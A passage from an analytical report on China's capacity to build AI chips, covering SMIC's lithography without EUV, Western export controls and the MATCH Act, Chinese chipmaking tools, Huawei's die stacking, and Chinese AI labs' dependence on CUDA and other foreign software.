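The most direct evidence against Epoch AI's forecast for the next two years would be CXMT reaching a yield near SK Hynix's by the middle of 2027, together with teardowns that find Chinese HBM in Ascends from many batches. More than 100 Atlas 950s in operation by late 2027 would also be hard to reconcile with the forecast, since they would contain over 800,000 950DTs. Falling Ascend prices would be further evidence against it if shipments were rising, but not if Chinese companies had gone back to buying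 Nvidia's chips. If engineers found a way to run decode well on cheap memory, HBM would stop being the limit, although Nvidia would benefit from that too.

The US government could also quickly change the forecast by licensing sales of HBM. Ten million 24-gigabyte stacks, fewer than Chinese firms stockpiled in late 2024, would be enough for about two million 950DTs after packaging losses, more than doubling Huawei's output. To make those chips, Huawei would need another five million logic dies from SMIC, or 100,000 more wafers at the defect rate in the phone-chip example.

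## Whether China can make the machines that make advanced chips

SMIC prints the logic dies for Huawei's newest AI chips on foreign lithography machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the ASML machines already installed in China produce every advanced chip the country makes. Chinese factories can now buy Chinese machines for several other steps in chipmaking, but a Chinese company did not begin low-volume production of the type of lithography machine SMIC needs until 2026.

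### How SMIC prints fine circuits without EUV

Engineers describe a pattern of parallel lines by its pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The smallest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is 2 × k₁ × λ ÷ NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. They use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, so their limit is 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 71 nm. The limit for a standard EUV machine, with an NA of 0.33, is about 20 nm. In practice, factories print pitches somewhat larger than these limits.

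SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, has wires at a pitch of 32.5 nm, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found in a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Halving a 71 nm pitch gives 36 nm at best, so SMIC has to divide it by four. It does this on the tightest layers with self-aligned quadruple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware:

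1. The machine prints lines at a wide pitch.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line.
3. It removes the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so there are now twice as many lines.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, using the walls as the new lines.

This produces unbroken stripes, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop, so further exposures cut the stripes where the wires should end.

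Each exposure requires coating the wafer with light-sensitive resist, developing the resist, etching the wafer and stripping off the remaining resist. *The Fab*, an unsigned online book, cites industry estimates that 7 nm logic takes 30–34 exposures without EUV and about nine with it. ASML's fastest immersion machines can expose 330 wafers an hour, so if each wafer needs 32 exposures, one machine can finish only about ten wafers an hour. Extra exposures also add defects. If each exposure ruined 1% of the dies, 91% would still work after nine exposures and 72% after 32.

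Alignment is the hardest part. At a 32.5 nm pitch, the wires are about 16 nm wide, and even ASML's best immersion machines can misalign one pattern with another by up to 2.5 nm, or 15% of that width. A cut that lands too far off can sever the wrong wire or leave two wires joined.

The wires in SMIC's N+3 are closer together than the 36 nm pitch in Intel's newest chips, but wire spacing alone doesn't determine how many transistors fit on a chip. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the 224 million of TSMC's N3P. Its density is closest to that of N6, a TSMC process from 2020, which Notebookcheck lists at 108 million. N6 uses EUV for several layers, so reaching its density without EUV is impressive. SMIC's engineers also saved space by building transistors with fewer fins, the silicon ridges that carry the current, and by placing electrical contacts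 directly on top of the gates that switch the transistors.

Most of the improvement over SMIC's previous process came from tighter wiring, with little change to the transistors, according to the chip analysis firm TechInsights, as Fudzilla reports. This approach is risky because wiring this fine needs near-perfect alignment. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects "significant yield challenges". SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach about 137 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

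### Who controls which machines

The Dutch government blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 under American pressure. In October 2022 the United States restricted machines for any Chinese factory making advanced chips, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added their own licensing rules. The three sets of rules cover much the same equipment but restrict it in different ways.

| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
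|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV lithography | Licence for factories that make advanced chips | Licence for the machines themselves |
| Etching and deposition | Licence for advanced factories, and for some tools anywhere in China | Japan licenses listed types of tool |
| Inspection and measurement | Much the same as for etching | The Netherlands has licensed some tools since April 2025 |
| Spare parts and servicing | American companies and citizens need a licence to support an advanced factory | Largely still allowed for installed machines |

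The United States could use its foreign direct product rule to restrict its allies' exports without their agreement. But when it extended the rule to chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands. A Chinese factory that cannot buy an American tool can therefore sometimes buy a Japanese one. For example, according to Epoch AI, the controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching deep vertical holes through silicon but not Tokyo Electron's.

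The biggest gap is in lithography. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, some Chinese factories can still import ASML's NXT:1980Di, a machine that can make 7 nm chips. The controls rely on the buyer keeping its promise to use the machine for older chips. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) calls such rules a patchwork that Beijing "easily bypasses using front companies". Ricketts also complains that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors.

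Ricketts and Senator Andy Kim sponsored the MATCH Act, which would close these gaps. The House version dates from 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April (AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026)). It would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and written restrictions on SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and the memory maker YMTC into law. Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers later dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures.

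On 8 December 2026 a version of the act appeared in both the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill. Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, describes its terms:

- Allies get 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, after which the United States applies its own rules to their companies' tools.
- Servicing machines in Chinese chip factories requires a licence.
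- Factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies are exempt.
- The rules expire after five years.

If the president signs the bill by the end of December, the allies' deadline will be no later than the end of May 2027. The same drafts would require the Commerce Department to refuse Chinese companies licences for the most powerful AI chips. Congress could vote within days, although Senator Ruben Gallego said just before the text came out that the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until next year (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)).

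The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the MATCH Act. His government says the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the company's sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

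The servicing licence could be the most important part of the bill, because machines that go without parts and repairs produce less each year, while a ban on new machines limits how fast SMIC can grow. Chinese factories have prepared by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market to keep older ASML machines running. Nobody outside those factories knows how long that would work at 7 nm, where a small loss of alignment ruins dies.

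### What China bought before each rule

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because buyers were hurrying to get machines before Dutch licensing rules took effect. ASML said it was also catching up on old orders. China spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment of all types in 2024.

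China's share of ASML's machine sales then fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second (TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026)). Sales to China have fallen less than these shares suggest, because ASML's sales to everyone else are growing quickly. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose by half in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects its total spending on such equipment, including Chinese machines, to grow from $44.3 billion in 2026 to $60.7 billion in 2028.

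The controls have not reduced China's output of 7 nm chips because of these earlier equipment purchases. SMIC developed its N+3 process largely on equipment bought before 2022, with some Chinese tools added. If maintained, these machines can keep making chips, whereas Huawei will use up its stock of foreign memory.

### Chinese machines by type

Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to China's semiconductor industry association. The government had aimed for 30%.

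| Type of machine | Chinese share of purchases, 2025 | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Over 40% | Naura |
| Inspection and measurement | 25% | SiCarrier |
| Lithography | 18% | SMEE, Aishengna |

Naura was the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment by sales in 2025, ahead of America's KLA, which specialises in inspection. It took in 27 billion yuan ($4 billion) in nine months, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen firm with reported links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025. YMTC bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. It is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools.

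These shares measure spending, and most Chinese factories make older chips, which are easier to make equipment for. Factories must also buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers, so they place some orders to comply with the rule rather than because the tools are good. But a rise from 10% to 35% in three years is hard to explain by the rule alone, since a factory with bad etching machines would produce very few working chips.

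The lithography figure overstates China's capability, because most of those machines are for older chips or for packaging. SMEE's best machine in regular production prints 90 nm features without immersion. In 2023 it announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips but never deployed it. Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the kinds of photoresist that DUV machines use, so even an all-Chinese machine would depend on imported photoresist, mainly from Japan.

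In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a reason to sound gloomy, because they wanted more state money and fewer, larger companies, but the description is still unusually frank.

### From a prototype to a fleet

News reports often fail to distinguish between a working prototype, a production tool, and a fleet. A working prototype shows that the physics and basic design are right. A production tool keeps its speed and accuracy around the clock in a real factory for months. A fleet is dozens of such machines that behave almost identically, with enough parts and engineers to keep them all running. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that advanced chipmaking requires high throughput as well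 as precision.

China's immersion DUV machines are somewhere between the first stage and the second. SMIC has been testing one since September 2025. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed Shanghai company had started making them. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which has absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the startup that built the machine at SMIC. The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will use the first ones to test their production lines. "Mass production" overstates this, since ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year.

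The Yuliangsheng machine is comparable to one ASML introduced in 2008, according to press reports. The new machines reportedly print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but nobody has published their speed or alignment accuracy. They contain many critical parts from Japan, and supplier delays have held the 2026 total to about five.

If the machines turn out to be accurate enough, it wouldn't take many of them to matter. Suppose one runs at half the speed of ASML's best, 165 wafers an hour, for 60% of the time:

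- Exposures a year: 165 × 24 × 365 × 0.6 ≈ 870,000
- Wafers a month, at 32 exposures each: 870,000 ÷ 32 ÷ 12 ≈ 2,300

Twenty machines could handle about 45,000 wafers a month, ten times what Huawei's 2026 Ascend 950s need at the defect rate in the phone-chip example. The estimate is crude, because N+3 probably needs more exposures than ordinary 7 nm chips and a less accurate machine would ruin more dies. But it means the alignment accuracy of the first five machines matters more than whether Aishengna delivers 20 or only 12 next year.

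China's work on EUV lithography is still at an early stage. A prototype completed in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025 fills almost an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had not made working chips, and Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had yet to expose a wafer. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and hired former ASML engineers. People in the project said building it would have been "nearly impossible" without those engineers. More than 3,000 researchers are reportedly involved, and Huawei coordinates the work. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources think 2030 is more realistic.

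The light source is one part of an EUV machine in which China is still far behind. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and guides the light with mirrors, each of which absorbs about 30% of it. Only about 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so the source must be very powerful. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, which would make each exposure take roughly six times as long. A Chinese startup showed a 15-watt source in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*.

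The AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China might use its own machines for large-scale commercial chip production. One method starts from the year China's industry began work and adds the time the global industry needed. The other starts from the old ASML machine that best matches China's current one and adds the time ASML took from there.

| | 7 nm with immersion DUV | 5 nm with EUV |
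|---|---|---|
| From the start of the industry's work | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| From the closest ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These dates are a starting point for a forecast. China might be faster because it knows which approaches worked for ASML, can hire ASML's people and steal its secrets, and can use AI for software and simulation. It might be slower because its suppliers have less experience than the German companies that make ASML's optics and lasers, and because its chipmakers have been reluctant to risk production on Chinese machines.

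UBS is more optimistic about DUV. In September 2026 its analysts expected high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years, but no EUV machine within a decade. Part of the difference is that UBS forecasts when China will build the machines in volume, while the AI Futures Project forecasts when factories will use them to make 7 nm chips in volume. In 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an 80% chance of "yes" to *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). Definitions explain even more of the gap between this forecast and UBS's, because a company can market a machine years before anyone makes money with it. With ASML's EUV machines, that took about 13 years, from 2006 to 2019.

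The AI Futures Project's dates for DUV look late. Its later date for each method counts the years up to 2018, when TSMC began making 7 nm chips, although ASML had a capable machine by 2015. SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips and has customers waiting for them, so it has no reason to repeat that three-year gap. The forecast also predates the July reports. Large-scale use around 2030 or soon after seems plausible if the first machines pass their tests. There is no similar reason to expect much from EUV before the late 2030s, since China has a light source but no machine that prints chips.

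### LogicFolding

Huawei also plans to raise transistor density without better lithography by splitting a circuit between two or more dies and stacking them, a method it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can hold up to twice as many per square millimetre of the package. Some signals that used to cross the die on long wires can take a very short vertical path, which saves time and power.

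The dies need far more connections than the solder bumps used in HBM stacks can provide, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which directly joins tiny copper pads on the two surfaces. Huawei reports that its first partly folded chip, a 2026 phone processor, has 54% higher density, 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed.

Huawei apparently counts transistor density differently from outside analysts. It gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, presumably the Kirin 9030, whose process analysts put at 113 million. Huawei's target for 2031 is 400 million, which it presents as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Adjusted by the same ratio, that target would be about 290 million, only 30% above the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

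Stacking could make each Ascend chip much faster, but it would not give China many more transistors in total. A stacked chip needs about as much silicon from SMIC's wafers as a flat chip with the same number of transistors.

Large AI chips are harder to fold than phone chips, mainly because of yield and heat. Both dies in a stack have to work. If 70% of small phone dies are good, about half of all two-die stacks will be good (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The 800 mm² die in Epoch AI's example has a 12% yield, so only about 1% of stacks would be good. Dies the size of the Ascend 950's have a 35% yield, so about 12% of stacks would be good. Huawei can avoid much of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only good ones. But Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding relies mainly on bonding whole wafers together, which leaves some good dies attached to bad ones.

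A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, or 0.07 watts per square millimetre on a 137 mm² die. An AI chip that drew 400 watts over 800 mm² would produce 0.5 watts per square millimetre. Folding it into two layers would put the same heat into half the area, raising the figure to 1, about 14 times the phone chip's, and the heat from one layer would have to escape through the other. Shorter wires reduce the power somewhat, but not nearly enough to offset this.

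These problems explain why Huawei plans to practise on three more generations of phone chips before the first folded Ascend, the 990, arrives in 2030. Phone chips sell in the tens of millions, so the factory has many chances to find mistakes. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process. Its chips would then have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as the unfolded Ascend of the same year.

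Export controls do not block the first, two-layer stage. Chinese companies can import wafer-to-wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group, die-to-wafer bonders from the Dutch company Besi, and the machines that polish and align the surfaces. The controls do cover tools that fill deep vertical connections with metal, which Huawei will need more of when it goes beyond two layers. Chinese buyers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. The increase may reflect demand from Huawei's partners, but Besi also sells equipment for ordinary packaging. Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so a ban on foreign ones might delay China less than the ban on lithography machines does.

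### A lasting barrier or a delay

Controls on chipmaking machines arguably last longest because a rival has so much to copy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Chip designs are easier to replace, as Huawei has shown. Chips are also easier to smuggle because they fit in a suitcase, while a machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers. By the time China reaches TSMC's 2020 level, TSMC will have advanced further.

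Gregory Allen argues in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that export controls can "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts to build its own AI chips. He takes seriously a claim that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made to President Xi in February 2025. Ren said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028. The growth of Chinese toolmakers in etching and deposition supports Allen's argument. The controls gave them customers they had struggled to win, and their share kept rising.

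Both arguments can be right about different machines. For etching and deposition, the controls seem to impose a delay of a few years, part of which has already passed. For immersion DUV, they may hold until about 2030, roughly when the MATCH Act's five-year term would end. The case for a lasting barrier is strongest for EUV, although "lasting" here means 10 or 15 years, which is long only by the standards of AI.

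Several developments by the end of 2028 would change this assessment. If SMIC or CXMT makes chips for sale on Aishengna machines, with yields close to those from its ASML machines, the DUV barrier will be nearly gone, although Japan could restore much of it by withholding parts if the machines still depend on them. An EUV prototype that prints working chips by 2028 would put China ahead of every date in the AI Futures Project's forecast, but it would still have to be developed into a production tool. A servicing ban could provide the earliest evidence. If SMIC's output of 7 nm chips falls within a year of losing ASML's engineers, China's existing factories are more vulnerable than they appear.

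## How far Chinese AI depends on foreign software

Chinese AI companies use foreign software, most of it American, to program Nvidia's chips, build models and design new processors. The US government can cut off some of this software quickly, as it did with chip design software for almost six weeks in 2025. But much of it is free code that Chinese companies have already copied and that nobody can take back.

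| Software | Leading foreign suppliers | Can the US withhold it? | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI on chips | Nvidia (CUDA) | In effect, by withholding Nvidia's chips | High for training, much lower for inference |
| Frameworks for building models | PyTorch Foundation | Not the versions already published | Low |
| Chip design (EDA) | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Yes | High for advanced chips |
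| AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Partly, because users can hide where they are | Depends on how good Chinese models are |

### What CUDA does

An AI model is a long series of operations on large grids of numbers, called matrices. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation on the chip. When a line of code multiplies two matrices, the software has to pick a kernel that suits their size, cut the matrices into pieces, spread the pieces over thousands of arithmetic units and fetch each piece from memory before its unit runs out of work. CUDA includes a compiler that turns kernels into machine instructions, libraries of ready-made kernels, a library that moves results between chips, and tools for finding out why a program is slow or wrong.

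Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and gives it away, but it runs only on Nvidia's chips, so the US government does not need to restrict it separately. According to CSIS, a company that stops using CUDA has to solve many very hard problems that CUDA already solves for free.

Huawei's CANN, first released in 2018, has a counterpart to each part of CUDA, but it has fewer ready-made kernels and more bugs. In September 2024 even Huawei employees found it "difficult and unstable to use", according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites. Poor software can leave most of a chip's performance unused. Epoch AI notes that the choice of program for serving a model can change the model's speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

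### Why Nvidia code runs badly on an Ascend chip

Most of a model's code specifies what to calculate and needs few changes to run on another chip. But engineers often have to rewrite the kernels, which are the parts that specify how a particular chip does the calculations.

A programmer using an Nvidia chip writes instructions for one thread, which handles a small piece of data, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Engineers call this single instruction, multiple threads (SIMT). While some threads wait for memory, the chip works on others. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses single instruction, multiple data (SIMD), in which each instruction works on a whole block of numbers. The programmer has to move the block into a small buffer beside the arithmetic unit at the right moment. This design works well for multiplying large matrices but badly when a program needs small items from scattered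 places in memory.

DeepSeek's recent models use sparse attention. For each new token, the model selects the earlier parts of the text that seem most relevant and reads only those. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the model often has to read data scattered across memory.

Engineers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured the effect for *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 910Cs. (Post-training is the shorter stage after pre-training, in which a model learns to follow instructions or do specialised work.) The chip's matrix units were busy more than 90% of the time during ordinary matrix multiplication, but its other main arithmetic units were busy only about 9.5% of the time during sparse attention. The sparse attention kernels took roughly a quarter of all computing time, more than the two main kinds of matrix multiplication together.

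The engineers started with open-source software, which reached 11.67% of the chips' theoretical speed. They raised this to 34.22% by changing how they divided the model among the chips and rewriting the slowest kernels. Before the tuning, 1,000 chips did as much work as about 340 did afterwards. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, describes what appears to be the same project and reports a cluster of about 1,000 chips.

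A laboratory that has tuned its code closely to Nvidia's chips loses more by switching to others. DeepSeek wrote some of its code in PTX, a language below CUDA that is close to Nvidia's machine instructions. PTX gave it fine control over each chip, but PTX code does not run on Ascend chips. CSIS expected a full move from CUDA to CANN to take DeepSeek several years. Google made a similar switch, from its TensorFlow software on Nvidia chips to its JAX software on its own chips. It needed two or three years to get much benefit from the switch, and it kept both systems going for a long time afterwards.

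### What is making the switch cheaper

In August 2025 Huawei said it would open-source CANN and promised to publish most of the code by the end of that year. Access to the source code lets more people work on its faults, because customers can find out why a kernel fails and repair it without waiting for Huawei's engineers.

Newer programming languages also reduce the amount of code tied to one chip. In Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, a programmer describes an operation on blocks of data, and a compiler works out many of the details for the chip. Someone still has to write a good compiler for Ascend, but everyone can then use it. DeepSeek uses a similar language, TileLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says that kernels written in TileLang replaced the vast majority of the hundreds of small operations the model would otherwise have needed.

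The most demanding kernels still need separate work for each type of chip. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread over many chips, and DeepSeek wrote a kernel that calculates with one group of experts while data for the next is in transit. In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips, this method ran general inference 1.50–1.73 times as fast as good conventional code. But the kernel it published alongside the model was for CUDA.

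Huawei also changed the hardware. The Ascend 950 supports SIMT alongside SIMD, so programmers can write some kernels much as they would for Nvidia chips. Huawei cut the chip's minimum memory fetch from 512 bytes to 128, so a sparse model that needs scattered 128-byte pieces of data no longer wastes the three quarters of memory bandwidth it lost on the older design. Existing CUDA programs still won't run on the 950 unless someone adapts them.

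Other Chinese chipmakers try to keep their software closer to what programmers already know. Hygon's AI chips use software compatible with ROCm, AMD's deliberately similar alternative to CUDA. Developers trained an image generator on 224 Hygon chips this way, according to *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026). Moving to these chips still took "substantial software engineering" and help from Sugon, the server maker. The cluster was also tiny compared with those used to train leading language models.

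AI itself may do more than any of this to reduce the effort required. The Shenzhen team built an AI agent called AuraKernel to tune Ascend kernels. It tries different ways of dividing up the data, guided by a mathematical optimiser. Kernel writing suits AI agents because a computer can check whether a kernel's output is correct and measure how fast it runs. Nvidia gains less from such agents because it already has good kernels.

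### DeepSeek's failed training run

DeepSeek's failure to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 is the best-known evidence of how hard it is to leave Nvidia. Government officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its next model, R2, but the team never completed a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, which cites the Financial Times. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, kept Ascend for inference and delayed the release.

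The software was only part of the problem. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that analysts complained of unstable chips and slow links between them, and that one researcher considered Huawei's software worse than Nvidia's. It is hard for outsiders to tell hardware faults from software faults. When a training run stops after three days, the cause could be a bad cable, an overheated chip or a fault in the communication library, and good software would have recovered from many such failures.

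DeepSeek kept preparing its models for Chinese chips. In August 2025, while the failure was in the news, it released V3.1 in a number format that it said suited "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). The format uses 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 950, which customers could not yet buy, can handle these directly, but the 910C cannot.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

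On 17 June 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and it takes far more computing power than post-training. Less than two weeks later, Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) describes it as the largest Chinese model trained on domestic chips.

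Meituan said it had pre-trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips in just over a month without having to return to an earlier saved version. It did not name the chip, but 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026) reports that it was Huawei's Ascend. Meituan had been working with Chinese chips since 2023 and had to write many kernels that Nvidia's customers get ready-made. According to 杨's *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (2026), Meituan cut the cluster's average daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised the usable share of the chips' speed 1.5-fold.

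Published figures suggest that training LongCat-2.0 took roughly three times as much computation as training V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia H800s in 2024. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. LongCat-2.0 uses an average of 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, while V3 uses 37 billion and was trained on 14.8 trillion.

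| | DeepSeek V3 | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 42 million (50,000 chips for 35 days) |
| Operations per chip per second | 330 trillion | 67 trillion |

Training LongCat-2.0 took three times as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek's V3 but 15 times as many chip-hours, so Meituan got only a fifth as much work out of each chip-hour. If the chips were 910Cs, Meituan used about 9% of their peak 16-bit speed, and if they were the older 910Bs, about 18%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meituan, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in faster 8-bit numbers and the formula for estimating the arithmetic leaves out some of the work of reading long texts, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. Chinese chips can now train a very large model, but doing so takes a lot of chips, and China is short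 of them.

Other developers have followed the same route with smaller models. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical report from the state-owned China Telecom, describes pre-training a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic and short of memory bandwidth, so the engineers chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones. This made the multiplications fewer but larger and sped up training by about 10%. China Telecom says it is now training a trillion-parameter model.

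Baidu trained ERNIE 5.1 on its own Kunlun chips, according to 数智前线. The voice and language software company iFlytek says it built Spark-X2.6, which has 293 billion parameters, entirely on Chinese computing infrastructure (Zhang (2026), *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, a state-run newspaper's report on the launch). iFlytek's early switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, in 2023, took a large engineering effort. Huawei assigned several hundred people, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers were working on the switch at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei.

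| Model | Pre-training chips | Chips for serving users |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 (Meituan) | Chinese, reportedly Ascend | Chinese, reportedly Ascend |
| Xing 4, 285B (China Telecom) | Ascend 910C | Designed for Ascend |
| Spark-X2.6 (iFlytek) | Chinese | Chinese |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | Nvidia, reportedly | Ascend, among others |

DeepSeek reportedly still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. In June, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, treated even the post-training of V4 on Ascend as a leap and wrote that Chinese chipmakers still struggled with training. DeepSeek now plans to train V5 on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which relays a Chinese newspaper's report from several industry sources. If DeepSeek succeeds after failing in 2025, it will have needed about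 two years to make the move, roughly as long as Google did.

### Running finished models on Chinese chips

Inference is much easier to move off foreign software than training. It needs fewer kernels because it never adjusts the model's weights, and it doesn't require operators to keep tens of thousands of chips synchronized for weeks. If a server fails during inference, a few users wait longer, while a failure during training can stop the whole cluster.

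On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a version of the software it uses to serve its models. It runs on Huawei's Ascend 950 and on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek already uses it on Ascend to serve its V4.1-Flash model to large numbers of people. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that small companies can now build on DeepSeek's work instead of starting from scratch. The article appeared in the state-run *Global Times*, which has an interest in reporting Chinese successes, but the code is public and anyone with an Ascend 950 can test it.

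DeepSeek says each Ascend card earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT card would earn back Huawei's September price of about 250,000 yuan in 88 days of continuous use. Electricity, servers, staff and idle hours would make the real payback time much longer. Still, a company with such revenue seems to have little reason to refuse Ascends because of the software.

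DeepInfer's Nvidia version supports Blackwell data-centre chips, which the US government does not normally let Nvidia sell in China. DeepSeek may rent these chips abroad, may have obtained smuggled ones, or may have written that version for users in other countries.

### Open-source frameworks

Programmers usually describe their models in a framework, which calls the kernels for them, so they rarely write kernels themselves. Most AI researchers use PyTorch, which began at the American company Meta and has belonged to an independent foundation since 2022. Its licence lets anyone use, copy and change the code for free. American export rules generally do not apply to published software, and a Chinese company with a copy of PyTorch could keep using it even if they did.

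This is a much weaker form of dependence than relying on a vendor such as Synopsys, which can refuse to renew a customer's licence. PyTorch's open-source licence does not need renewing. Chinese developers could still lose help with future versions and convenient access to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website where programmers share most open-source code. GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in 2019 because of American sanctions. A similar step against China would seriously inconvenience developers for a few months while they moved to Chinese sites and worked out which copies were up to date.

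Nvidia has a subtler advantage because developers usually write and test new PyTorch features on its chips first, so Huawei's engineers have to keep catching up. In response, Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation and contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. This mechanism lets Huawei add support for its own chips without asking others to change the main program.

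China also has its own frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle in 2016, and Huawei released MindSpore in 2020. China Telecom used MindSpore for its Xing 4 models, which shows that a Chinese developer can build a large model without PyTorch. Few have a good reason to, because most published research code is written for PyTorch and has to be translated for use in another framework. MindSpore and PaddlePaddle are more valuable as insurance against losing access to foreign frameworks.

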